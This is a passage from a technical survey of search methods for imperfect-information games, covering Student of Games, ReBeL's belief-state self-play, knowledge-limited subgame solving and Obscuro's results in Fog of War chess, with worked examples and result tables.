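Student of Games played chess well but was much weaker than AlphaZero. In Go, it won only two of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that used 8,000 simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden. CFR maintains probabilities for many actions, while a player of chess or Go needs only one good move.

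The program also trailed the specialists in poker. It beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand over 3.1 million hands. (The paper calls the ±3 a 95% interval in one place and a standard error in another, but the lead is significant either way.) Against the same opponent, Supremus had won by 176 and ReBeL by 45. One likely handicap is that Student of Games could use only one bet size per hand, drawn at random between half the pot and the whole pot. Local best response, limited to calling and folding, lost to it by 434 ± 9 mbb per hand, about as much as it had lost to DeepStack.

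Student of Games had its best result in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive, Mr. X, through London. The detectives see which type of transport he takes but learn his location only in certain rounds. The strongest earlier program, PimBot, samples possible locations for Mr. X and runs a tree search with hand-written rules. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, using 400 simulations per move while PimBot used 10 million. PimBot played no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million, so more computing time alone would probably not have let it catch up.

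For every public state it evaluates, Student of Games has to list all the private situations each player could be in. Poker has 1,326 possible hands, and Mr. X in Scotland Yard can be in one of 199 places. In games with many more possibilities, listing them all takes too much computation, and Schmid and colleagues suggest using a random sample instead.

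## ReBeL: search over public belief states

Noam Brown and three colleagues at Facebook AI Research published ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning) in 2020. Unlike DeepStack, which learned its values from random situations, ReBeL learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. It runs the same search in training and in play. In its announcement, Meta AI contrasted ReBeL with Pluribus, which searched during play but not while it was learning. DeepStack had used opt-out values to keep its searches safe, and ReBeL instead plays the strategy from a randomly chosen CFR iteration rather than the average strategy.

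### A game whose moves are whole strategies

Brown and colleagues start from the card game with a referee, in which players announce their action probabilities for every card and nobody has private information. The state of that game is a public belief state. A move is a whole strategy for the current decision, specifying how often the player would fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does. This value is the amount the first player wins on average when both players follow an equilibrium from there on.

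A public state without the ranges has no such value. A value network therefore has to take both players' beliefs as input, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out. A network given a player's private card instead would evaluate a position that the opponent can't respond to.

AlphaZero could in principle search the referee's game directly, but there are too many moves. Even if players could not randomize and had to pick a single action for each card, they would have 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴, moves to choose from. ReBeL avoids listing them by using how the value of a public belief state depends on the ranges.

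### The values of hands are slopes

The guessing game from Coin Toss, in which Player 1 gains a point if Player 2 guesses wrong and loses one otherwise, shows how. Let q be the probability of heads in the public belief state. Player 1 then wins 1 − 2q on average if Player 2 guesses heads, and 2q − 1 if Player 2 guesses tails. Player 2 picks the guess with the lower number, so the value of the state is

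V(q) = min(1 − 2q, 2q − 1).

The graph is a tent that rises to zero at q = ½ and falls to −1 on either side. In general, any fixed strategy for Player 2 gives Player 1 a value that is linear in Player 1's own range, because Player 1's best result with one hand doesn't depend on how likely the other hands are. In equilibrium, Player 2 holds Player 1 to the lowest of these linear functions at each point. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so the graph never bends upward.

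At q = 0.6, Player 2 guesses heads, so heads is worth −1 to Player 1, tails is worth 1, and V is −0.2. Both payoffs can also be read from the graph of V, which has slope −2 at q = 0.6. Extending the straight line from that point to q = 1, where heads is certain, gives the value of heads, −0.2 − 2 × 0.4 = −1. Extending it to q = 0 gives the value of tails, −0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.

Brown and colleagues prove that this works in every two-player zero-sum game. If β is a public belief state and s is one of Player 1's hands, then

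v₁(s | β) = V₁(β) + g · ŝ.

On the left is the value of the hand, which is the most Player 1 can expect with it when Player 2 follows an equilibrium strategy of the subgame. ŝ is a list with a one for hand s and zeros for all the others, and g is a *supergradient* of V₁ with respect to Player 1's hand probabilities. A supergradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of a concave function at one point and lies on or above it everywhere else. (For the formula to make sense, Brown and colleagues extend V₁ to lists of probabilities that don't add up to one, by rescaling them first.)

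The graph has only one supergradient wherever it is smooth, but it has many at the peak of the tent, since any line through the peak with a slope between −2 and 2 stays above the graph. Each of these lines corresponds to a different equilibrium. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability h, heads is worth 1 − 2h and tails is worth 2h − 1. Each pair of values averages to zero, so the state has a single value even though the value of each hand depends on the equilibrium.

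CFR needs the values of hands, so ReBeL's network learns those instead of the single number V. Its target is the average of the hand values that ReBeL's own searches produce for a public belief state. Averaging causes no problem at a peak, because an average of supergradients is also a supergradient. The theorem implies that a network could learn V alone, and the hand values could then be computed from the slope of V. Brown and colleagues see no immediate use for this, but suggest that it could help in games with billions of possible hands.

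### Learning by self-play

ReBeL generates its training data by repeating the following loop:

1. It builds a subgame from the current public belief state to a fixed depth, which in hold'em is the end of the betting round, and draws the number of one CFR iteration at random.
2. It solves the subgame with CFR-D, the decomposition method of Burch and colleagues. On each iteration, it works out the ranges that the current strategies produce at the edge of the subgame and asks the network for hand values there.
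3. When the solver reaches the chosen iteration, ReBeL plays out that iteration's strategies until it arrives at the edge. During training, one of the two players also makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the network sees some unusual lines of play.
4. Once the solver has finished, ReBeL averages the hand values at the start of the subgame over all iterations. It stores them, together with the public belief state, as a training example.
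5. The state at the edge, with the ranges from the chosen iteration, becomes the start of the next subgame. The loop continues until the game ends.

The random draw in the first step trains the network on the kinds of states that the solver needs to evaluate. CFR's strategies vary widely between iterations, and the solver needs values for the ranges that all of them produce. If ReBeL trained only on the ranges from the final average strategy, the network would get little training on the states that the solver evaluates during those iterations.

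Brown and colleagues prove that the loop converges if an ideal memory replaces the network. The memory returns the latest stored value for a state it has seen and zero for any other. Subgames that reach the end of the game need no network, so their values become accurate first, up to CFR's own error. In an earlier subgame, the first CFR iteration always uses the same strategies and therefore queries the same states. Once those states' values have settled, the second iteration's strategies no longer change, and the same reasoning applies to each later iteration up to T. The final error is at most C/√T for any public belief state that could come up in play, where C depends on the game.

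In poker, a second network outputs a starting strategy for each subgame. ReBeL computes a best response to this strategy and scales up the resulting regrets as if CFR had already run 15 iterations.

Brown and colleagues compared self-play training with training on random ranges in *turn endgame hold'em*, a version of no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically check or call in the first two rounds. The network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. The self-play network was about as exploitable as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. According to Brown and colleagues, top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. The comparison isn't quite fair to DeepStack, whose generator produced more realistic ranges than random ones and whose network grouped similar hands.

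### Playing a random iteration

In training, ReBeL has access to both players' strategies. Against a real opponent it doesn't, but it still needs a range for each player to start a search. Using the opponent's computed equilibrium strategy to fill the gap is unsafe, as in the doubled rock-paper-scissors game, where the second mover ended up with "always rock". Brown and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that a program can safely play rock every time in one game if it had only a 40% chance of choosing that strategy.

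At the start of each search, ReBeL draws an iteration at random. It plays that iteration's strategy until the end of the subgame, then starts its next search from the ranges that the iteration's strategies imply for both players. It uses these ranges even though the opponent may be playing quite differently. Sokota and colleagues call them "fictitious beliefs".

The doubled game shows why this is safe. Suppose one search covers the first mover's choice and a second covers the reply. In the first search, CFR updates the first mover's strategy, and the network gives the value of rock, paper and scissors against the second mover's best reply. With regret matching and exact values, the first five iterations are as follows.

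| Iteration | First mover: rock, paper, scissors | Second mover's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | rock |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | scissors |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.13, 0 | paper |
| 4 | 0.47, 0.19, 0.33 | rock |
| 5 | 0.51, 0.38, 0.11 | paper |

A second mover who draws iteration 2 assumes that the first mover plays paper 80% of the time, and answers with scissors. A first mover who knew which iteration was drawn could play rock and win two points. Without that knowledge, the first mover faces rock with probability 2/5, paper with probability 2/5 and scissors with probability 1/5, which happens to be the equilibrium strategy.

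With other numbers of iterations the match is only approximate, but it can't be far off. Call the first mover's strategy on iteration t xₜ, the best reply yₜ and the first mover's payoff u. If R is the first mover's total regret after T iterations, the best any fixed action a can do against the random draw is

maxₐ (1/T) Σ u(a, yₜ) = (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) + R/T ≤ R/T.

The equality is the definition of regret. The inequality holds because the game's value is zero, so the first mover can't win anything on average against a best reply. CFR keeps R below a constant multiple of √T, so the second mover's possible loss shrinks like 1/√T.

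For longer games, the proof works backwards from the end. In the last subgame, drawing an iteration and playing its strategy gives the same expected result as playing CFR's average. In the subgame before it, the values at the edge are those of strategies that ReBeL will actually play on average, so CFR-D's convergence theorem applies, and the same argument works for each earlier subgame. If the network's error is at most δ, ReBeL's expected play is within C₁δ + C₂/√T of an equilibrium. (The published theorem multiplies the second term by δ as well. This must be a slip, since a perfect network would then make even a single CFR iteration exact, and the steps of the proof contain no such factor.)

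The guarantee holds only on average over draws, and a single draw can produce terrible play. With uniform draws from 1,000 iterations, one search in ten would use a strategy from the first 100, when CFR has barely started. ReBeL therefore uses Linear CFR, which weights each iteration by its number and reduces that chance to about 1%.

Brown and colleagues prefer random draws to opt-out values because the extra constraints had made safe search play worse than unsafe search in earlier tests. They also point out that a gadget game can lead to ranges the network never saw in training. The first reason has since weakened, because Kubíček and colleagues' refined gadget matched unsafe solving at its best, though only in small games.

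### What the program can't change

ReBeL does not need to store or estimate opt-out values, but its guarantee depends on its randomly sampled search iterations matching, on average, a strategy that approximates an equilibrium. This restricts the program in three ways.

ReBeL needs a solver with low regret, not just an accurate one. If an exact method gives the first mover's strategy as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on every iteration, the second search may return "always rock" each time, which loses to paper. CFR avoids this because a run of rocks raises the regret for paper, so the first mover shifts toward paper and the best reply changes.

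ReBeL also has to search with the same number of iterations and the same depth in play as in training, because hands have no unique values at the peaks of the value function. When the first mover's mixture is exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the values of rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and −2 if the second mover replies with rock, but −1, 0 and 2 if the reply is paper. Both sets are correct, but if the network has learned the first and the search in play then returns paper, CFR has corrected for a reply that ReBeL doesn't make, and the draws no longer balance. Changing the number of iterations can cause such a mismatch, and it can also lead to ranges the network wasn't trained on.

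Schmid considers this a serious drawback. In his description, ReBeL simulates CFR-D by solving subgames unsafely and assuming that the result matches the strategy behind the learned values, so the program can't use extra time to search for longer. AlphaZero can, and its strength in chess and Go depends partly on doing so. Schmid and colleagues note that AlphaZero trains with 800 simulations per move and can use far more in play, as can Student of Games. Brown and colleagues write that random draws would work with any value network for public belief states, including DeepStack's, but their theorem assumes a network trained to convergence by ReBeL's own procedure.

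Finally, ReBeL can't search again in the middle of a subgame. Suppose a single subgame covers both moves of the doubled game, as in the CFR run from the first section. The first mover's first four strategies were the uniform mixture, always rock, one-third rock with two-thirds paper, and always paper. If the second mover drew one of these iterations and then searched again for the best reply, it would find rock, paper, scissors and scissors, respectively. A first mover who always played rock would win an average of 0.75 points a game against these replies, compared with at most 0.25 against the original average strategy. More iterations might not help, because CFR kept the first mover's regret low against the second mover's original strategies, not against these replies. In poker, ReBeL therefore has to follow one search for a whole betting round. If the opponent makes a bet that isn't in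 the subgame, ReBeL adds it and responds anyway, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Sokota and colleagues list the same restrictions and add that the strategy can change abruptly when the ranges change slightly. They propose a regularised version of ReBeL that would remove all these problems.

### CFR-AVG

The table of iterations also shows why it is hard to make the network accurate enough for CFR-D. Between the second and third iterations, the first mover's probability of playing rock jumps from 0.20 to 0.87. Such swings can continue however long the solver runs, so the network may have to be accurate for almost any range.

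Brown and colleagues' alternative, *CFR-AVG*, queries the network with the ranges that the average strategies produce. In the same example, the average probability of rock moves only from 0.27 to 0.47, and later changes get smaller. The network can specialize in a narrower set of ranges, and the solver can sometimes reuse values from the previous iteration. In theory, CFR-AVG converges as fast as CFR-D.

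The difficulty is that CFR still needs hand values for the current iteration's strategies to update its regrets. Giving the network both sets of ranges worked relatively badly in early tests. Brown and colleagues instead recover the current values by subtraction. With plain CFR, if v̂ₜ is the network's estimate for the average strategies after t iterations, the solver uses

vₜ = t · v̂ₜ − (t − 1) · v̂ₜ₋₁.

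For example, if a hand's estimated value is 0.50 after nine iterations and 0.52 after ten, the value for the tenth is 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70. Multiplying by t magnifies small errors in single iterations, but these errors cancel over a run because the values from T iterations add up to T times the latest estimate.

Nobody has proved that this shortcut, which ReBeL used for its headline poker results, is sound when the search stops before the end of the game. It converged in every setting that Brown and colleagues tried in turn endgame hold'em. With perfect values, it did better there than CFR-D, while the version of CFR-AVG with a proof did worse. In the full game, ReBeL trained with CFR-D lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb per hand, whereas ReBeL trained with the shortcut won by 9 ± 4.

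### Results in hold'em

Brown and colleagues gave ReBeL less knowledge of poker than earlier programs had. It keeps all hands separate, uses one value network for every betting round and never searches beyond the current round. But they chose its bet sizes manually, with at most nine actions per decision. Generating games for training took about 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

The table gives winnings in mbb per hand. The ± figures are one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

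| Opponent | ReBeL | Earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | Modicum 11 ± 5 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | Libratus 63 ± 14, Modicum 6 ± 3 |
| Local best response | 881 ± 94 | DeepStack 383 ± 112 |
| Dong Kim | 165 ± 69 | Libratus 29 ± 78 |

ReBeL beat both competition winners, but its margin over Baby Tartanian8 was small, and Libratus had beaten the same program by far more. The results therefore don't show that ReBeL was stronger than Libratus.

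Local best response lost heavily to ReBeL, so the test found no weakness. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced it as a fast way to estimate how exploitable a poker program is. It is much less useful for ranking programs that pass, because a bigger loss for local best response doesn't imply that the program is less exploitable. Schmid reports that DeepStack won between 383 and 775 mbb per hand against it, depending on which bets local best response could make.

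ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had played Libratus. Kim played from home, at up to four tables at once, and was paid between $0.75 and $2 a hand depending on the result. ReBeL never needed more than five seconds for a decision. Kim's raw loss was 358 ± 188 mbb per hand, which AIVAT's correction for luck reduced to 165 ± 69. The corrected loss is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30 to 300. Kim had lost less to Libratus, but the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty.

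Brown and colleagues called this superhuman performance. Two of the paper's four conference reviewers objected that one human opponent was too few to establish that, and one of them also asked whether the local-best-response figures were comparable across methods. Both objections seem right, although few poker specialists would have been a harder test than Kim.

Brown and colleagues published ReBeL's code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, because people could have used the poker program to cheat. Anyone who wanted to compare a new method with ReBeL at hold'em therefore had to rebuild it. *RL-CFR* (2024) did this to test a program that learns which bet sizes to consider. In one example, the rebuilt ReBeL raised to two big blinds. The new program then considered raises to 3, 8.8 and 16.21 big blinds, and estimated that these were worth 10 mbb per hand more than the standard 4, 6 and 10. In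 another example, including the smallest possible bet was worth an estimated 42 mbb per hand. These estimates each cover a single situation, but they suggest that hand-picked bet sizes made ReBeL play somewhat worse.

### Results in Liar's Dice

Liar's Dice is small enough for exploitability to be measured directly. Each player secretly rolls one or more dice. The players then take turns making ever higher claims about how many dice in total show a certain face, until one of them challenges the last claim. Dice showing the highest face count toward any claim.

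Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL with CFR-D and with *fictitious play*, an older method in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the other's average strategy so far. They compared it with the same kinds of solver run on the whole game. All versions used 1,024 iterations, but ReBeL looked only two moves ahead and used its network for the rest. The table gives exploitability.

| Method | One die, 4 faces | One die, 5 faces | One die, 6 faces | Two dice, 3 faces |
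|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, whole game | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| CFR, whole game | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ReBeL with CFR-D | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

ReBeL came close to an equilibrium in all four games, but with CFR-D its exploitability was roughly ten times that of CFR on the whole game. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because ReBeL's strategy is an average over random draws and Brown and colleagues estimated it from 1,024 playthroughs, which makes the figures upper bounds. The rest presumably comes from network error. Accepting this loss only makes sense in games too large to solve whole, and nobody can check the exploitability in those games.

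### Larger games

ReBeL builds each subgame in full before solving it. This is practical in poker, where players have a few bet sizes to choose from and chance only deals cards. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) began as an adaptation of ReBeL to competitive Pokémon battles in which each player commands two creatures at a time. Both players choose simultaneously from about a hundred combinations of moves, and each pair of choices can have hundreds of random outcomes. Under these conditions, the program came to resemble Student of Games, growing its search tree gradually within a computing budget. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people on a public ladder and entered the top 500 at its peak. Its policy network alone lost even to a simple search, so most of its strength came from searching.

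A growing tree doesn't solve a different problem, which hidden information causes. Like Student of Games, ReBeL has to list every private situation that either player could be in. Brown and colleagues name reconnaissance chess, in which players see only small parts of the board, as a game where the list would be far too long. Hidden information affects the search as well as the network. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) points out that planning over public belief states divides its computing time among all the decision points compatible with what everyone knows. If the players share no knowledge except the number of moves so far, the program has to improve its play in every situation that could arise at that point in the game, although it is in only one of them.

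## Fog of War chess: search when little information is public

Listing every private situation is practical in hold'em, where each player has one of 1,326 hands and the two players' hands combine in about 1.6 million ways. In Fog of War chess, or dark chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. They win by capturing the enemy king, and they get no warning when they are in check. Very little of what happens is visible to both players, so a public state contains far too many private situations to list.

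Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate how large information sets and public states can get in Fog of War chess. Suppose both players advance all their pawns until the two rows block each other, then rearrange their other pieces on the three ranks behind. Each side can arrange those pieces in about 2 × 10⁹ ways. A single information set can therefore contain about 2 × 10⁹ positions, and the public state can contain the square of that, about 4 × 10¹⁸. Information sets usually stay much smaller because both players try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, their program Obscuro had an average of 17,264 possible positions to consider.

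Determining which positions belong to the public state is also hard. In one position after two moves each, White has knights on c3 and h3 and Black has advanced two pawns. In another, White has a knight on f3 and Black's queen is on h4. Each player can tell these two positions apart, but when the game is in the first, the players don't have common knowledge that the second is ruled out. White can't rule out a third position, in which Black couldn't rule out a fourth, and so on until the chain reaches the second. The shortest such chain, found by computer search, has nine links.

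### Leaving out high-order knowledge

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) proposed *knowledge-limited subgame solving* (KLSS), which never builds the public state. It starts with the searching player's current information set, the order-1 set. The order-2 set adds every history that the opponent would consider possible at some history in the order-1 set. The order-3 set adds every history that the searching player would consider possible at one of the newly added histories. Continuing until no new histories appear would give the set that earlier methods solve.

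For an odd number k, the order-k method works as follows:

1. It freezes the searching player's strategy at the blueprint everywhere except in the order-k set and the play that follows from it.
2. It deletes all histories outside the order-(k + 1) set. The new solution can't change the opponent's best play there.
3. Some histories belong to the order-(k + 1) set but not to the order-k set. The searching player's strategy is frozen in these, so their payoffs depend only on what the opponent does. The program adds those payoffs to the opponent's options in the subgame and discards the histories.
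4. It adds a gadget with opt-out values and solves what is left.

In Zhang and Sandholm's small example, chance draws a number from 1 to 4 and both players pick heads or tails. The searching player learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half. The opponent can recognize 1 and 4 but can't tell 2 from 3. If the number is in the lower half, an order-1 search keeps histories 1 and 2 and drops 4, which the opponent would never confuse with either. The opponent might confuse 3 with 2, so the search includes history 3, but only as a fixed payoff for each of the opponent's choices. With the searching player's strategy there held at equal chances of heads and tails, the opponent loses 1.5 points on average by picking heads and 1 by picking tails.

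At order 1, the program can also merge histories that lead to the same chess position. This loses some information about what the opponent has seen, but Zhang and Sandholm expect it to do little harm in chess, where the placement of the pieces matters more.

### How separate improvements can add up to a worse strategy

Unlike the earlier gadget methods, KLSS is not safe. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with another matching game. Chance draws a number from 1 to N and shows it only to the searching player. Both players then pick heads or tails, and the opponent wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't. With N = 100, the searching player's blueprint picks heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so an opponent who always picks heads wins 0.04 points a game on average.

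Suppose the number is 17. An order-1 search with the max-margin gadget treats the strategy for the other 99 numbers as fixed and always picks tails at 17, to offset their excess of heads as far as possible. This change alone would be an improvement, lowering the overall frequency of heads to 51.48% and the opponent's winnings to about 0.03. But the program makes the same calculation for every other number, so it always picks tails, and an opponent who also picks tails wins a full point every game. Exploitability rises by a factor of 25, and the factor grows in proportion to N.

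The program has tried to correct the whole error at every information set. This is most dangerous when the blueprint has a systematic fault, such as folding slightly too often with every hand.

### Ways to restore safety

The simplest remedy is to write each solution permanently into the blueprint and play only from the blueprint. Zhang and Sandholm prove that exploitability then never rises. In the example, the program would switch to tails at the first three different numbers it searched and to mostly tails at the fourth. That would bring heads to exactly 50% overall, and later searches would not change the strategy. However, the program has to store every solution, and each search improves play only in later games, not in the one in progress.

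Alternatively, the program can search only at information sets that don't affect one another. Two of its information sets are linked if some information set of the opponent overlaps both. Before play, the program picks a group that has no linked pairs and includes every earlier decision on the way to each member. If the blueprint is within ε of equilibrium, the strategy stays within ε when the program searches only in this group. The program can pick the group at random so that any information set may be included. In the example, all 100 information sets are linked to one another, so the program could search in only one game in 100. In ordinary chess none are linked, so it could always search.

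A third result needs neither restriction but gives a weaker guarantee. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, order-1 search at every information set produces an *affine equilibrium*, a weighted combination of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to one but may be negative. It does as well as an equilibrium strategy against any opponent who plays one. Other opponents may be able to beat it, but only by leaving equilibrium, which makes them exploitable too. The theorem has limited practical use because a program with an exact equilibrium doesn't need to search, and the matching example shows that a nearly exact one is not enough.

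In *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) changed the search itself. Their Safe-1-KLSS, which they prove is safe, requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every possible opponent strategy, instead of limiting only the opponent's best result at each information set. In the matching example, the program would do worse against an opponent who always picks tails if it picked heads less often at 17, and worse against one who always picks heads if it picked heads more often, so it has to keep the 52%. This illustrates Zhang and Sandholm's later objection that the condition holds the program close to its blueprint, which is a serious drawback when the blueprint is bad.

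For larger games, Liu and colleagues add *opponent-limited subgame solving*, which restricts how the opponent can reach the subgame and what they can do in it. This makes the subgame much smaller, and some of the safety remains in the limit. In medium-sized poker games, both methods ran orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole public state. Opponent-limited search also improved play in a two-player version of Mahjong that was too large for the older methods.

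### Tests in small games

Zhang and Sandholm also measured how often plain order-1 search does harm. They made systematically flawed blueprints by forcing the player to choose every action at least occasionally, then applied the search at every information set. The table gives exploitability for seven of their ten tests, with payoffs scaled between −1 and 1.

| Game | Blueprint | After order-1 search |
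|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, four cards, random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Goofspiel, four cards, increasing order | 0.17 | 0 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Dark Hex, 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Matching pennies with 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability fell in nine of the ten tests. The exception was a matching game in which each player learns only that the number is one of two, and the two players' pairs overlap. Zhang and Sandholm treat it as a toy game and conclude that the method is safe in practice. But it had by far the longest chains of mutual uncertainty, with up to 99 links, compared with 13 in Dark Hex and at most four in the others. The nine successes are therefore weaker evidence for games like Fog of War chess than they appear.

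### From the first program to Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's first program for Fog of War chess used order-1 search to a limited depth. It beat a simpler version, which considered hidden information only one move ahead, by 59.5 to 40.5. It then lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, the top-rated player on chess.com's Fog of War blitz list. It often gained a large advantage in these games but lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

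Its successor, Obscuro, has no strategy for the full game and uses the strategy it computed on the previous move as its blueprint. It also keeps a complete list of the positions that fit its observations, usually fewer than a million. This is too many to analyze, so the program works with at most a few hundred. If the tree left over from its last search contains too few of the possible positions, it draws more from the list at random.

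For each position it adds, Obscuro assumes that the opponent knows where every piece is. It sets the opt-out value, measured as its own payoff, to the lower of the chess program Stockfish's evaluation of the position and the result Obscuro expected after its last search. Taking the lower value keeps Obscuro from overrating positions that are winning only for a player who can see the board.

Obscuro keeps the whole order-2 set and lets the solver revise its own strategy throughout it, in effect treating the set as the public state. Zhang and Sandholm call this *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving* (KLUSS). KLUSS would fix the failure in the matching game with 100 numbers, because the opponent can't tell the numbers apart and all of them are in the order-2 set. When the chains are longer, discarded histories can still affect the right decision, so KLUSS has no general guarantee.

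The extra histories also help Obscuro bluff, because they include positions that Obscuro can rule out but its opponent may not be able to. In one self-play game, White captured on d6 with an unprotected bishop. Black couldn't see whether White's queen was on d1 defending the bishop, so recapturing would have risked Black's own queen. The 2021 program lost track of such possibilities after a few moves, while Obscuro can keep them in its tree and plan longer bluffs.

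Obscuro switches between the max-margin and re-solving gadgets, sometimes several times during one search. It uses max-margin as long as the opponent gains nothing by entering the subgame. If approximation errors make this impossible, max-margin would be too pessimistic because it focuses on the worst case, so Obscuro uses re-solving, which takes into account all the situations where the opponent gains. The re-solving gadget distributes half of its weight uniformly and the other half according to the opponent's strategy in the previous search.

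Like Student of Games, Obscuro alternates between solving its tree and extending it, with a faster variant of CFR as the solver. Student of Games lets both players explore when it chooses where to extend the tree. In Obscuro, only one player explores, in much the same way, while the other follows their current strategy, and they swap roles after each extension. The program can therefore ignore positions that neither player would try to reach. With five seconds per move, its trees averaged about 1.07 million histories and a depth of 10.7 single moves.

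Obscuro evaluates the leaves of its search tree with a one-move search by Stockfish 14, which treats the position as if both players could see everything. The search returns a single number and takes no ranges as input, so it can't be right in general when information is hidden, as the doubled rock-paper-scissors game showed. Zhang and Sandholm justified the same method in the 2021 program by arguing that material counts for most of a chess evaluation and that a deep enough search should reduce the error. When the tree reaches a new information set, the solver starts from Stockfish's preferred move instead of a uniform mixture, which keeps the position's value from dropping suddenly when the program extends the tree there.

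Obscuro plays the solver's latest strategy, not the average. It mixes at most three moves when the search has found a strategy that satisfies all the opt-out values, and otherwise plays the single most probable move. It needs some randomness because an opponent who could predict its moves would in effect be playing ordinary chess. For example, after 1. c4 d5, White gains almost a pawn on average by mixing a quieter knight move with an occasional queen move to a4, where the queen attacks the king along a diagonal that Black can't see. Obscuro itself sometimes loses as Black in two moves this way, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

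### Which parts have a proof

Zhang and Sandholm prove that, with unlimited time, their way of growing the tree brings the solver's average strategy as close as desired to an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game. If a position is still missing when the tree stops growing, neither player's strategy reaches it with lasting probability, because otherwise the program would have added it while the other player was exploring. The missing positions so can't change what either player would get by deviating.

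The theorem doesn't cover the rest of Obscuro. It assumes a search of the complete game, but Obscuro discards histories, samples positions and stops after a few seconds. The theorem also concerns the average strategy, and nobody has proved that this solver's latest strategy converges. Zhang and Sandholm measured the latest strategy and found that a player could typically gain about half a pawn by deviating within the tree. That figure excludes errors from Stockfish and from the discarded histories. The usual definition of safety hardly applies, because Obscuro has no full-game blueprint whose exploitability it could preserve.

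### Matches

Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor for its games against people. The table gives its results.

| Opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
| Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

The second row leaves out 17 games, mostly because of disconnections or opponents who left early or lost on purpose. The last match took place over two days in 2024, with ten games a day, so the top-ranked player had a night to study the first ten. Equal players would produce a result this lopsided only 1.2% of the time. Obscuro was therefore very probably the stronger side, but after only 20 games, its true expected score could still be between about 56% and 94%. The match also gave the human far less opportunity to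 find a lasting weakness than Libratus's opponents had in 120,000 hands.

To find out what each technique contributed, Zhang and Sandholm had Obscuro play versions of itself without it.

| Change to the opponent | Games | Score of the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evaluation instead of Stockfish | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| Unrestricted mixing of moves | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Frozen subgames | 1,000 | 58.0% |
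| Both players explore when the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| Uniform weights in the re-solving gadget | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Stockfish's evaluation made the largest difference. The simple version counted only material and visible squares but still scored 55% over 10,000 games against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, so the improved search outweighed the better evaluation in that match. Restricting randomness helped more than unfreezing the subgames, though it has no support from equilibrium theory. These matches measure strength against a closely related program that doesn't target weaknesses, so a change could raise the score and still make the program more exploitable.

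Obscuro also became stronger with each doubling of its thinking time from 1/16 of a second to 16 seconds per move, although the longer-thinking version's score fell from 56.4% in the first comparison to 52.3% in the last. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, tested a method that continues training a neural network during play. In their large games, more computing time helped searches over the whole public state but, in contrast to Obscuro's results, seemed to hurt knowledge-limited ones. Their knowledge-limited version kept only the order-1 set and assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint, so it lacked both the wider subgame and the opt-out values that Obscuro uses.

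## Discontinuities: which quantities jump and why it matters

A small change in the ranges or opt-out values at the start of a search can completely change its answer. Sokota and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of both opt-out methods and ReBeL. How much it matters depends on the quantity, since some always vary smoothly and others can jump without affecting play much.

### Matching pennies

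In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the second mover wins a point if the choices differ and loses one if they match. If the first mover picks heads with probability p, replying with tails earns 2p − 1 on average and replying with heads earns 1 − 2p. The best reply therefore earns |1 − 2p|. The table shows what happens around p = ½.

| | p = 0.499 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.501 |
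|---|---|---|---|
| Second mover's value | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Second mover's best probability of heads | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| First mover's value when holding heads | 1 | anything from −1 to 1 | −1 |
| First mover's value when holding tails | −1 | minus the value for heads | 1 |

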